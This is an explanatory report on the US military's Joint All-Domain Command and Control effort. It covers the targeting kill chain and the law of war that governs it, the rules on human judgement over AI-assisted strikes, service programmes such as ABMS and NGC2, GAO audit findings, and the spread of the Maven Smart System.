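# AI in US military command and control: Joint All-Domain Command and Control and the rules on human judgement over the use of force

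## What do command and control, battle management and a decision to use force involve?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is an effort by the US Department of Defense (DoD) to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the US armed services into one network. Artificial intelligence (AI) in the network sorts data, identifies possible targets and proposes strikes. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has a policy on how much human judgement the use of force requires. Both the network and the policy build on an older practice of giving orders and choosing targets, and on the law that governs it.

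### Who commands and who buys the equipment

Command is the authority to give orders to a force, together with responsibility for the result. Control is steering that force while it carries out the orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, defines the two as one activity in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Battle management is the part of this activity that involves running the fight once the commander has given direction. For example, a general exercises command by ordering that enemy missiles must not reach a port. Officers then manage the battle by watching the launch sites on their screens, choosing which one to deal with first and sending an aircraft there.

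The organisations that prepare American forces are separate from those that fight with them. The six military services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard) recruit, train and equip forces, and eleven combatant commands conduct operations. Seven of the commands are each responsible for a region, such as the Middle East for Central Command, and four for a task that crosses regions, such as transport. A combatant commander therefore works across several domains (the military's word for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as areas of operation) with equipment that several services bought.

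This division partly explains why the data do not flow. GAO found that, in the past, DoD largely put each system's performance ahead of its ability to connect with others. Two radars bought this way may record a position in different formats or hold their data at different levels of secrecy. Mills and Rosario, writing for an Army engineering command in *Connecting the battlefield* (2026), call the result "stovepipes", a common military term. Analysts in an operations centre read from several displays and retype what they see into another system, a routine known as the "swivel chair". Better cables and software would remove only some of the obstacles. GAO also identified overly restrictive classification as a significant hindrance, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution.

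### From a sighting to a strike

In military use, targeting is the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each, and it begins well before anyone uses force, as the London defence institute RUSI points out in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026). American planners put most targets into a daily order for the air campaign, which takes about 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Targets that turn up too late for that order go through a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before its May 2026 revision, divides this procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is informally called the kill chain.

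The wording dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The other services follow the same sequence, which appears in the Department of Defense's joint targeting publication, *JP 3-60* (2018). The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force also share a single manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022).

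Suppose that a satellite passes over a desert in wartime and photographs a long truck that could be a mobile missile launcher.

In the *find* step, an image analyst uses priorities the commander set in advance to decide whether the shape merits a second look. If it does, the analyst nominates it as a potential target, although nobody has yet established what it is.

*Fix.* Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, point other sensors at the truck to confirm its identity and exact position. This may mean taking a drone away from another job. The staff can often make that decision themselves, but sometimes it must be made by the air component commander, who directs air operations for the joint force commander in charge of the whole campaign.

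*Track.* The truck drives off. Sensor operators keep it in view and update their estimate of how long it will remain exposed. If they lose it behind a ridge, they have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again.

The *target* step can be the longest, and it involves most of the decisions. Targeting officers choose the effect they want, pick an aircraft and a munition within reach, and estimate the damage to anything nearby. They check the location against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites. A military lawyer, or judge advocate, advises on the law and the standing orders about force, but only the holder of engagement authority can approve the strike. The joint force commander can delegate this authority to the air component commander, who can delegate it further, for example to the director of the operations centre. For certain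 sensitive targets, the authority stays with someone senior to the joint force commander.

In the *engage* step, staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon operator, here a pilot, who must receive and understand it before releasing the weapon. On a mission planned in the daily order, the pilot normally already has authority to engage. But the pilot may need clearance from a controller on the ground or aboard a radar aircraft to attack a truck that nobody had planned to strike.

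*Assess.* Sensors return to the site, and analysts judge whether the launcher is out of action and whether to recommend a second strike.

In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher with its own camera completes *find* and *fix* almost at once, and its crew may not need a lengthy approval. Staff also run steps in parallel to save time. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a compressed decision leaves less time for coordination, which raises the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and that a diverted aircraft may be carrying the wrong munition. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the chance that the launcher fires first.

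### What makes a strike lawful

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and customary rules, which bind states even without a treaty. Its rules apply to particular decisions in the kill chain.

An attacker has to know what a target is before attacking it. Positive identification means establishing this from observable characteristics, such as a truck's appearance or electronic emissions. Air Force doctrine calls for determining whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then its type and, where possible, its intent.

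Forces use identification to apply the rule of distinction, under which they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian object becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt, 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). The launcher is an easy case because the United States regards military equipment as a military objective without any case-by-case test of advantage. The bridge on the launcher's route is harder to classify because its status depends on how the enemy uses it and what destroying it would achieve at that time.

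Information is rarely complete, and American guidance on doubt has changed. DoD's Law of War Manual once denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision requires decision-makers to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, explains that decision-makers must act on an honest belief rather than speculation, but that the manual sets no fixed standard of proof. In a second Lieber Institute commentary on the *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former military lawyer objected that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so an adviser who cannot state how much certainty overcomes the presumption has little to offer a commander. The objection also applies to software, because the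 manual does not give programmers a confidence score that would be high enough.

The launcher is still a military objective if it stops beside a school, but the rule of proportionality then applies. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The staff estimates the civilian harm, but no formula converts that estimate into units of military advantage, so the commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

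Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. They might wait until the truck reaches open road or choose a smaller weapon, though soldiers under fire can do less. DoD insisted in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, its announcement of the revision, that the law does not prevent commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

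The extent of the duty is debatable. The manual says that practices to counter cognitive bias, such as training and having a separate team challenge the conclusion, go beyond what the law requires. The first Lieber Institute commentary disagrees, arguing that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and knows how to reduce it, doing so is surely a feasible precaution. On that reading, the law could require measures against undue trust in a computer's suggestion.

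Troops must also obey rules of engagement, which are orders for a particular operation about when, where, how and against whom they may use force. These rules often reserve approval of certain targets to senior officers. They are not law, and they may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. Leaders can therefore relax them a good deal without changing the law. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", a remark that Human Rights Watch criticised in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). The Air Force's written targeting doctrine has meanwhile become more protective of civilians. Its revision of 1 May 2026 added requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

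### Where AI enters, and where the human stands

AI can enter this process in three ways. It can sort information, for example by searching thousands of satellite images and flagging the one with a truck of the right shape. It can recommend action, for example by ranking the launcher above other targets and suggesting which aircraft should strike it. Or it can control the weapon, for example when a drone searches an area and dives on a launcher that its own software has recognised. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for this work, does the first two.

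Sorting data and making recommendations are hard to separate. Mills and Rosario list sorting data, identifying targets and analysing the enemy's options together as tasks for AI. But software that labels a truck "launcher" has already helped to identify it as a target, and the legality of the strike depends on that identification.

Three informal labels describe the human's position. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot strike until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without anyone intervening after activation. DoD's official classes of autonomous weapon match these labels only roughly, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just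 Security. The same equipment can also be given more than one label. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop.

The labels also describe little beyond the last moments before a strike. An officer who approves the attack on the launcher is in the loop whether she studied the evidence for an hour or for ten seconds, and whether analysts or software chose that truck out of thousands. Just Security makes a related point about the 2026 war with Iran, where AI automated or advised on parts of the kill chain before and after weapons were fired. Definitions that focus on the weapon do not readily capture those uses.

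### Which rules bind whom

Rules on military AI come in documents of very different weight.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The whole government, including the president | Congress, by a new statute; courts can strike it down |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Executive departments, within the limits of statute | The same president or a successor |
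| DoD directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | DoD's own personnel and organisations | The department's leaders, or the president by order |
| Strategy | Usually a department or one of its offices | Sets aims, and seldom obliges anyone to do a particular thing | Its issuer |

Federal statute makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser, and no defense secretary can give that role to someone else. The main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has no statutory protection, so it can be changed without a vote in Congress. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

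The Law of War Manual is hard to place in the table. Caroline Krass, then DoD's general counsel, described it in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel, but not necessarily the view of the US government as a whole. The department can rewrite the manual, but doing so does not release the United States from the treaties and customary rules that the manual interprets.

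Strategies are the weakest of these documents, even when senior officials sign them. DoD adopted a JADC2 strategy in March 2022 and issued several related plans and designs. Officials in the Air Force and at some combatant commands told GAO that the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control capabilities.

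## What is Joint All-Domain Command and Control meant to do, and who runs it?

For most of the two decades after 2001, American forces fought insurgents who could do little to jam their radios or threaten their satellites, and the Department of Defense shaped its communications around those wars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a background report for members of Congress, the department came to rely mainly on satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, and did not design these systems to work well under electronic attack. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to such a satellite and back, which is a long delay for anyone steering a robotic vehicle.

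China and Russia studied how American forces fight to find their weak points. China in particular set out to stop the United States from assembling large forces nearby, and to endanger the tankers, spy planes and command aircraft those forces depend on. American commanders got much of their picture of a battle from a few expensive aircraft of this kind. One was JSTARS, a converted airliner with a radar that tracked vehicles on the ground and a crew that directed strikes on them. Long-range missiles could keep such an aircraft too far away to see anything useful.

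The 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia first, made modernising command and control a priority. According to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023), the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set two goals for JADC2 in July 2019. The services were to share data on threats in a secure environment, and headquarters were to have links to their forces that let them carry out decisions faster than an opponent could. In 2023 the Defense Department added "Combined" to the name (CJADC2) to stress sharing data with allies.

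Speed matters because the situation may change before a slow decision is made. Officials told Congress's researchers that leaders in a future war might have to decide within hours, minutes or even seconds, while an air campaign's daily order takes days to prepare. In military language, a force acts inside its opponent's decision cycle when it strikes, moves and strikes again before the opponent reacts to the first strike. China is working on the same problem. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, described China's concept of Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as either a Chinese version of JADC2 or a countermeasure to it.

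*DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022), an official news article, gave the aim as connecting "any sensor to any shooter", the slogan officials first used to promote JADC2. The department compared the system to Uber, whose software matches a passenger with a driver by distance and travel time. JADC2 would match a target with the best-placed weapon, but unlike Uber, it would have to work on networks that an enemy may try to jam, and its users would need a commander's approval to act on a match. The slogan was also too ambitious. A thousand sensors and a thousand weapons make a million possible pairs, most of which would never be useful. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

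### Sense, make sense, act

The full JADC2 strategy is classified, but the Department of Defense's public *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) centres on the formula "sense", "make sense" and "act".

To *sense* is to collect data from every domain and combine them. In the missile launcher example, a satellite image, an intercepted radio call and a drone's video would arrive in one place and be linked to the same truck. To *make sense* is to work out what the data mean and what the enemy will probably do next. The department expects AI to speed this up, with machines passing data directly to each other and processing them before a person looks. To *act* is to decide and send the decision to the people who must carry it out, with help from planning and decision-support software. Human decision-making therefore comes under "act", after software has shaped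 much of what the commander knows.

The department divided the work into five lines of effort. The tasks in the right-hand column are examples GAO took from the strategy's implementation plan.

| Line of effort | Aim | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Let each service find, read and trust the others' data | Publish data in a catalogue with common interface specifications |
| People | Prepare leaders, doctrine and authorities for faster decisions | Develop the procedures and legal instruments for authorities approved in advance |
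| Technology | Build AI tools, a common design and networks that survive attack | Draw up a roadmap for AI and machine learning |
| Nuclear command | Connect with nuclear command and control "where appropriate" | Identify policies and capabilities that suit both nuclear and conventional command |
| Allies | Exchange information with partners quickly and securely | Update information-sharing agreements |

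The line of effort on people bears most directly on human judgement. The department wants "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". For example, a commander might decide in advance that a named officer may strike a certain type of launcher if it raises its missile, without asking again. This saves time when a launcher appears, but the commander has judged a category of events without seeing the particular launcher or the school beside it. The department did not specify in the summary how much the junior officer must still check, or whether software may determine that the triggering event has happened.

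The nuclear line is much vaguer and takes up only one sentence in the public text. The nuclear command system is meant to keep the president connected to American forces in a nuclear crisis. Sharing some sensors and communications with it could avoid duplication, but a fault or intrusion in the conventional network might spread to a system that has to work when other systems have failed. The public text gives AI no role in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

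With allies, the ideal is for each approved partner to see and act on data from every other partner's systems. The United States cannot arrange this alone. Officials at combatant commands told GAO that even if the United States has agreements with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put the two into one data-sharing network until they agree to share with each other.

The department also fears losing the communications that the network depends on. Its answer is mission command, an old practice in which a senior commander explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it when they cannot reach headquarters. The strategy calls for hard training with sensors and links damaged or completely cut off, so that units can fight without the network. Sceptics cited by the Congressional Research Service doubt that any network can reliably connect sensors to weapons amid heavy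 jamming and missile attack.

### How the parts would fit together

The architecture is easiest to understand by following a single report through it. Suppose an F-35 fighter detects the launcher, and the best-placed weapon belongs to an Army missile battery 200 kilometres away.

Military aircraft, ships and ground units use many kinds of radio and data link, and some cannot communicate with each other. Even the F-35 and the F-22, the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, could not exchange data directly when GAO examined them, partly because they have different communication systems. The Air Force planned to fit relay equipment to KC-46 refuelling tankers so that an F-35 could send data through them to a command centre on the ground. Software can also divide one physical network into several virtual ones, a technique called network slicing, so that requests for spare parts do not delay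 urgent targeting messages.

The battery's computer then has to interpret the report. This requires a data standard, an agreed format for details such as position, time and type of object. It also requires metadata, labels that might record which sensor produced the data and who may see them. An application programming interface (API) gives other software a fixed way to request the data. If the contractor that built a system owns the interface and keeps its details private, the government may be unable to connect anything else to that system.

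The next element is the cloud, meaning shared storage and computing power that users reach over a network. The department wants cloud services at several levels of secrecy, so that users see only what they are cleared to see. It also wants some of the computing close to the fighting, at the "tactical edge", where AI can process data and send less of it over fragile links.

Commanders and their staffs see only the applications on top, which show the map, the list of targets and the comparison of possible plans. The Maven Smart System is the most important of these applications.

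The department calls the shared data environment a "data fabric" and describes it as "federated". Data stay in the systems of the organisations that own them, and other users find and request them through common interfaces. Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, told GAO that there would be no single data store for the whole department.

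The drawback of a common standard is that the owners of old systems must change them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, tried another method. Its STITCHES program automatically writes software that connects two systems without changing either. The Air Force and Army have used it in experiments.

Analysts disagree about which part of the effort should get the money. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chose to focus on how data are organised, after the department had focused on making radios compatible for more than a decade. Todd Harrison, an analyst whose work the Congressional Research Service reviewed, wanted more spending on the networks themselves. Bryan Clark and two colleagues at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, favoured AI that changes how commanders make decisions. Others put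 management of the radio spectrum first, because jamming may require a response faster than any human can give. These proposals address different failures, since a report is useful only if a radio can deliver it and the receiving computer can read it.

### Why nobody can buy it

The Department of Defense describes JADC2 as an approach applied across the programmes that the services and defence agencies already run. The Joint Staff has told Congress's researchers that JADC2 will have no single programme and no budget line of its own, so Vergun's article is misleading when it calls JADC2 "a system being developed".

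There are practical reasons for this. Linking a whole battlefield would involve hundreds of systems, each with its own owner, contractor and replacement date, and no one could switch them all off and start again. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contrasted JADC2 with the traditional large defence programme, which takes years to settle requirements and more years to build before anyone can use it.

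JADC2 has no clear boundary. For an early inventory, officials counted any system with at least half of its planned funding related to command and control, which included radios, sensors and satellite links. Officials told GAO that the military departments still interpreted the definition of JADC2 differently when they filled in their lists.

The clearest definition so far dates from October 2024, when the department listed 12 functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform. They include tracking targets continuously across domains, managing authorities such as rules of engagement, and including allied forces in plans. One function is to generate possible courses of action and select the best. GAO's account of the list does not make clear how much of that selection software should do and how much staff officers should do.

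### What each service contributes

The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) began as a replacement for JSTARS. In 2019 the Air Force gave up the idea of another large aircraft and turned ABMS into a digital network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Its first demonstration, that December, sent data from F-22s to Army and Navy systems. In the second, an Army howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile. The Air Force then narrowed the programme to two early products, the relay on the KC-46 and cloud-based software that combines military and commercial data for North American air defence. ABMS is now part of the wider Department of the Air Force Battle Network, which also covers Space Force programmes.

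Project Convergence is a series of Army experiments. About 750 soldiers, civilians and contractors took part in 2020, when the Army tested AI and robotics in the Arizona desert. The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force brought systems to the 2021 event. For 2022, the Army planned to try more than 250 technologies, with allied forces taking part.

Units get their equipment through a newer programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which consists of connected hardware and software built on Anduril's Lattice platform. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year. In September 2026 III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The following month the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with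 I Corps (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army hopes to have two divisions working together on the system by the end of 2026 (Williams 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). Because the Army's new network rests on Anduril's platform and Maven comes from another company, Palantir, a joint picture depends on the two exchanging data.

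Project Overmatch, the Navy's part, is largely classified. Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, put a rear admiral in charge of it in October 2020 and told him to develop the networks, data architecture and analytical tools for a fleet that attacks from many directions at once. Gilday also ordered a separate plan for bringing unmanned ships and aircraft into the same architecture. Ships spread across an ocean cannot count on any one link, so the Navy's approach is to have software send any data over whichever network is available. The Marine Corps, which belongs to the Department of the Navy, also participates in the project.

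The Space Force provides much of the connection between the other services. Its Space Development Agency designed a "transport layer" of many small satellites in low orbit, roughly 1,000 kilometres up, that pass data to each other by laser and then down to forces on Earth. A companion "tracking layer" monitors for missiles. Signals take only a few milliseconds to reach low orbit, so the delay is shorter than with the older geosynchronous system. The network is also less vulnerable because an enemy would have to disable many satellites rather than a few large ones, although jammers can still disrupt the radio links to the ground.

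### Who decides and who pays

The defense secretary and the deputy secretary can order all these organisations to cooperate. Below them, different people set the requirements, control the money and use the product.

The Joint Staff leads the work on requirements. Its J6 directorate, which handles command, control and communications, developed the JADC2 strategy. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves the military's joint requirements. In April 2022 the council directed the Army, Navy and Air Force departments to follow a common reference architecture, a technical description of how their systems should connect.

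The cross-functional team that the deputy secretary created in January 2020 handles daily coordination. Its members come from the services, combatant commands and Pentagon offices. An officer from J6 led it at first, and by April 2025 J6 and the CDAO co-chaired it. The team can recommend how to spend money, but the military departments do not have to follow its recommendations. Officials from four of its working groups told GAO that this limited its role. The team's chair replied that the position had enough authority because the chair could take disagreements to senior bodies, including one led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both accounts can be true, because the ability to appeal gives the chair influence over a few major disputes, but the chair cannot appeal every routine decision about a radio or a data format.

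The military departments write their own budget requests and run their own purchases, so an Air Force official who must choose between a better fighter and a better link to the Army answers to the Air Force. Combatant commanders need links between the services in a war but depend largely on the services to buy them, and several commands have developed tools of their own. Indo-Pacific Command worked with Pentagon researchers on the Joint Fires Network, which gives headquarters a shared picture of targets and helps them plan strikes across the services.

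The CDAO, founded in 2022, has gained influence by providing tools and services that people use. About every three months it runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which commands try out software with live data. Maven has also spread far beyond targeting. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Software this widely used can set a standard without a committee ordering one, because anyone who wants to share data has a reason to make their data compatible with it. Its wide use also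 gives the department a strong reason to stay with a single supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has added pressure. The War Department made "battle management agents", AI software to help run a fight, one of the seven leading projects in his AI Acceleration Strategy.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth proposed a larger change on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and other robotic forces. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, called it the military's twelfth combatant command. Unlike most of the existing eleven, it would have "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so that the people who fight with drones work directly with engineers and companies to improve them. He cited Ukraine,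 where in his view the lesson was the ability to adapt rather than the merit of any one type of drone. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the military departments are to create new career fields for robotics and that each service will set up its own component of the command.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, and Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. In a memo of 30 November, they set 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operational capability, the point at which the command could begin limited work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports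 the memo's other deadlines, based on a copy Vincent obtained. The team is to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by 31 December 2026, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command of this kind in statute. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would be a weaker basis for the command, because Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has, and a later secretary could take them back.

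The new command would clearly take over part of the services' job of buying drones and training crews, but it is uncertain whether it would also direct how drones are used, as the regional commands do now. Its approved mission includes building and sustaining unmanned forces and delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean supplying drone units to other commanders or directing them in battle. Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buying powers, is a precedent. It prepares special forces, but regional commanders usually direct them once they deploy. If Hegseth follows that model, Central Command would still choose the targets for drones in the Middle East, while the new headquarters would decide which drones Central Command had and what software they carried. If the new command directed operations itself, two four-star headquarters could be running forces on the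 same battlefield and would need a clear rule on which could approve a strike.

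## How much of the joint system has been built?

By late 2026 the Department of Defense had widely used software for combining data and planning strikes, but it had not finished the network of sensors, headquarters and weapons it set out to build in 2019. Officials still described their joint command software as "fragmented deployments" in the budget papers for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. Nobody can say what share of the network is complete, because the department never fixed an end point. GAO found that the cross-functional team had ruled out any single defined end state in its briefings. The best independent evidence comes from two GAO audits, published in January 2023 and April 2025.

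### The Air Force programme and the 2023 audit

The Air Force wrote its first requirements for ABMS, its part of JADC2, in 2018, before DoD had a JADC2 strategy. In April 2020 GAO reported that the Air Force had started development without firm requirements, a plan for maturing the technology, a cost estimate or an affordability analysis. GAO recommended that the Air Force produce the last three and settle who had authority over the programme, and DoD agreed.

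In its 2023 audit, GAO examined what had happened since and how far the department had defined JADC2 as a whole. Over 15 months, its staff read plans, contracts and classified strategy papers and interviewed officials from the services, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. By then, ABMS had narrowed to two products.

| | Relay on the KC-46 tanker | Cloud software for North American air defence |
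|---|---|---|
| Original aim | Pass data from F-35 and F-22 fighters to command centres | Replace one old system and take in data from several others |
| Due date, as of January 2023 | Two prototypes in fiscal 2024, almost a year late | First operational version in September 2023 |
| Estimated cost | $246.6 million through fiscal 2024 | $338.4 million through fiscal 2025 |
| Main gap | The Air Force had dropped the F-22 without yet updating the requirements or cost estimate | The Air Force had not decided what the first version would do |

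The Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS and delivered no new capability. GAO attributed this partly to changes of plan and management, including three reorganisations since 2018. Programme officials cited three releases of the cloud software as evidence of progress. GAO answered that those releases had been used to move code to a cloud network, look for faults and collect early comments from users, but had not delivered a capability. The Air Force's cost estimators found it extremely difficult to predict what developers could finish on time when nobody had defined the product.

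The findings on JADC2 were similar. The department had not decided which existing systems would contribute or which new ones it needed, and it had no overall cost or schedule. Yet the cross-functional team recorded almost all critical tasks as on schedule. Both could be true because a task could consist of issuing a document. For example, the Pentagon's research office completed the first version of one task in February 2022 by delivering a set of technical standards.

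GAO made no new recommendations in 2023 but continued to track its four from 2020. The Air Force had carried out one, by naming an office to run ABMS, and had partly addressed the other three. DoD gave only technical comments on the draft report. GAO's next audit covered the joint effort as a whole and did not report whether the two Air Force products arrived on time.

### The minimum viable capability

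In February 2024, the Pentagon announced a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had asked for about six months earlier. The idea comes from software companies, which often release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use, and improve it based on users' comments.

Demarest reported that the capability connected some existing applications and data feeds for the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the Global Information Dominance Experiments, said that combining the data had produced new insights "without having to create any new programs". He attributed the gain to bringing data together, "AI aside". The department had quickly made real progress on a problem that earlier efforts had failed to solve.

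But the announcement did not show that the wider network existed. Connecting headquarters' applications helps a staff understand a battle, the "make sense" part of the strategy, but it does not mean that an Air Force sensor can pass a target to an Army missile battery, or that the links between them would survive jamming. Officials did not disclose exactly where the commands were using the capability, so outsiders could not examine it. They also presented the announcement as a signal to China, which gave them a reason to stress success. Fourteen months later GAO reported that the department still had no framework for tracking progress towards its goals.

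### Development by experiment

The CDAO revived the Global Information Dominance Experiments in 2023. In each one, it picks a pressing problem and tries to solve it by combining data that the commands already have, whereas the Air Force set requirements for its tanker relay and then tried to build it. The CDAO offers what works to other users and applies what it learns to the next experiment. By April 2025 it had held twelve experiments, covering data sharing among commands, finding and striking targets across the services, and working with allies.

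One result was a tool for spotting supply shortages in military plans. Planners used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to judge whether a plan was feasible. The CDAO connected two large data systems so that a planner could see a likely shortage at once and adjust the plan. Several commands adopted the tool.

The results for targeting are more striking but harder to evaluate. Central Command told GAO that data-sharing tools from one experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own series of experiments called Scarlet Dragon, said its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation. Its officials believed advanced AI could raise the number to 5,000. A team working around the clock on one target at a time would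 have about 26 minutes for each at 55 a day and 17 seconds at 5,000, although a real team can work on several at once.

These figures came from the units that ran or used the experiments, and they measure volume. GAO did not publish the starting number behind the tenfold increase or the share of targets that staff had identified correctly. Processing ten times as many targets shows that a command has a better system only if the additional targets are valid and worth striking.

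The method also spreads knowledge poorly. The organisers often recorded their lessons but did not share them widely, and officials at XVIII Airborne Corps said the lack of written guidelines made their approach hard for others to copy. The corps had produced 62 software updates in ten months during a deployment, and another unit with the same problems might have to write many of them again.

### The 2025 audit

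GAO's second audit ran from December 2022 to April 2025. It examined how the department defined CJADC2 and tracked its progress and spending, and whether the department was in a position to improve data sharing. GAO staff reviewed strategies and the results of the experiments, and interviewed officials from the services and all eleven combatant commands.

GAO illustrated the problem with the "swivel chair", in which analysts copy data by hand between systems, and contrasted it with an integrated model in which the data would flow together automatically. Integration would save analysts time, and it also matters for AI because software can sort only the data it can access. The department acknowledged in its modernisation strategy that its organisations could not use AI tools effectively on the large volumes of data entering these centres.

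GAO's main finding was that DoD had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or measure progress. GAO welcomed the list of 12 functions that the department issued in October 2024 as a clearer target. However, officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight of the eleven commands. Some officials asked for guidance on which capabilities to put first. The department had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025.

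Many of the obstacles involved restrictions on sharing data and had little to do with computing. Officials described a secret database that was critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia but was labelled off limits to all foreigners. The military departments can set the classification of their data, but this does not authorize them to move data between levels of secrecy. Intelligence agencies often do not provide data to the wider department. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview.

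GAO made three recommendations to the defense secretary:

- establish a framework with clear guidance for investment and a way to track progress;
- collect the lessons of experiments and operations and share them across the department;
- identify, assess and address the main obstacles.

DoD accepted the second and third recommendations in March 2025 and partly accepted the first. It argued that the secretary could already judge progress through "capability portfolio management", a process for reviewing related programmes together. GAO agreed that this could largely meet the first recommendation's aim, but said DoD had not fully implemented the process for CJADC2. On the second recommendation, DoD conceded that it had no department-wide store of lessons.

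### How Maven became the centre

The Maven Smart System gave the commands a working tool while the department was still developing a framework. In May 2024 DoD signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the system, under which the government orders what it needs up to a ceiling of $480 million. A year later, expecting more demand, the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

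On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget. His memo told officials to complete the transition by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, according to Harper. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the increase to the war with Iran.

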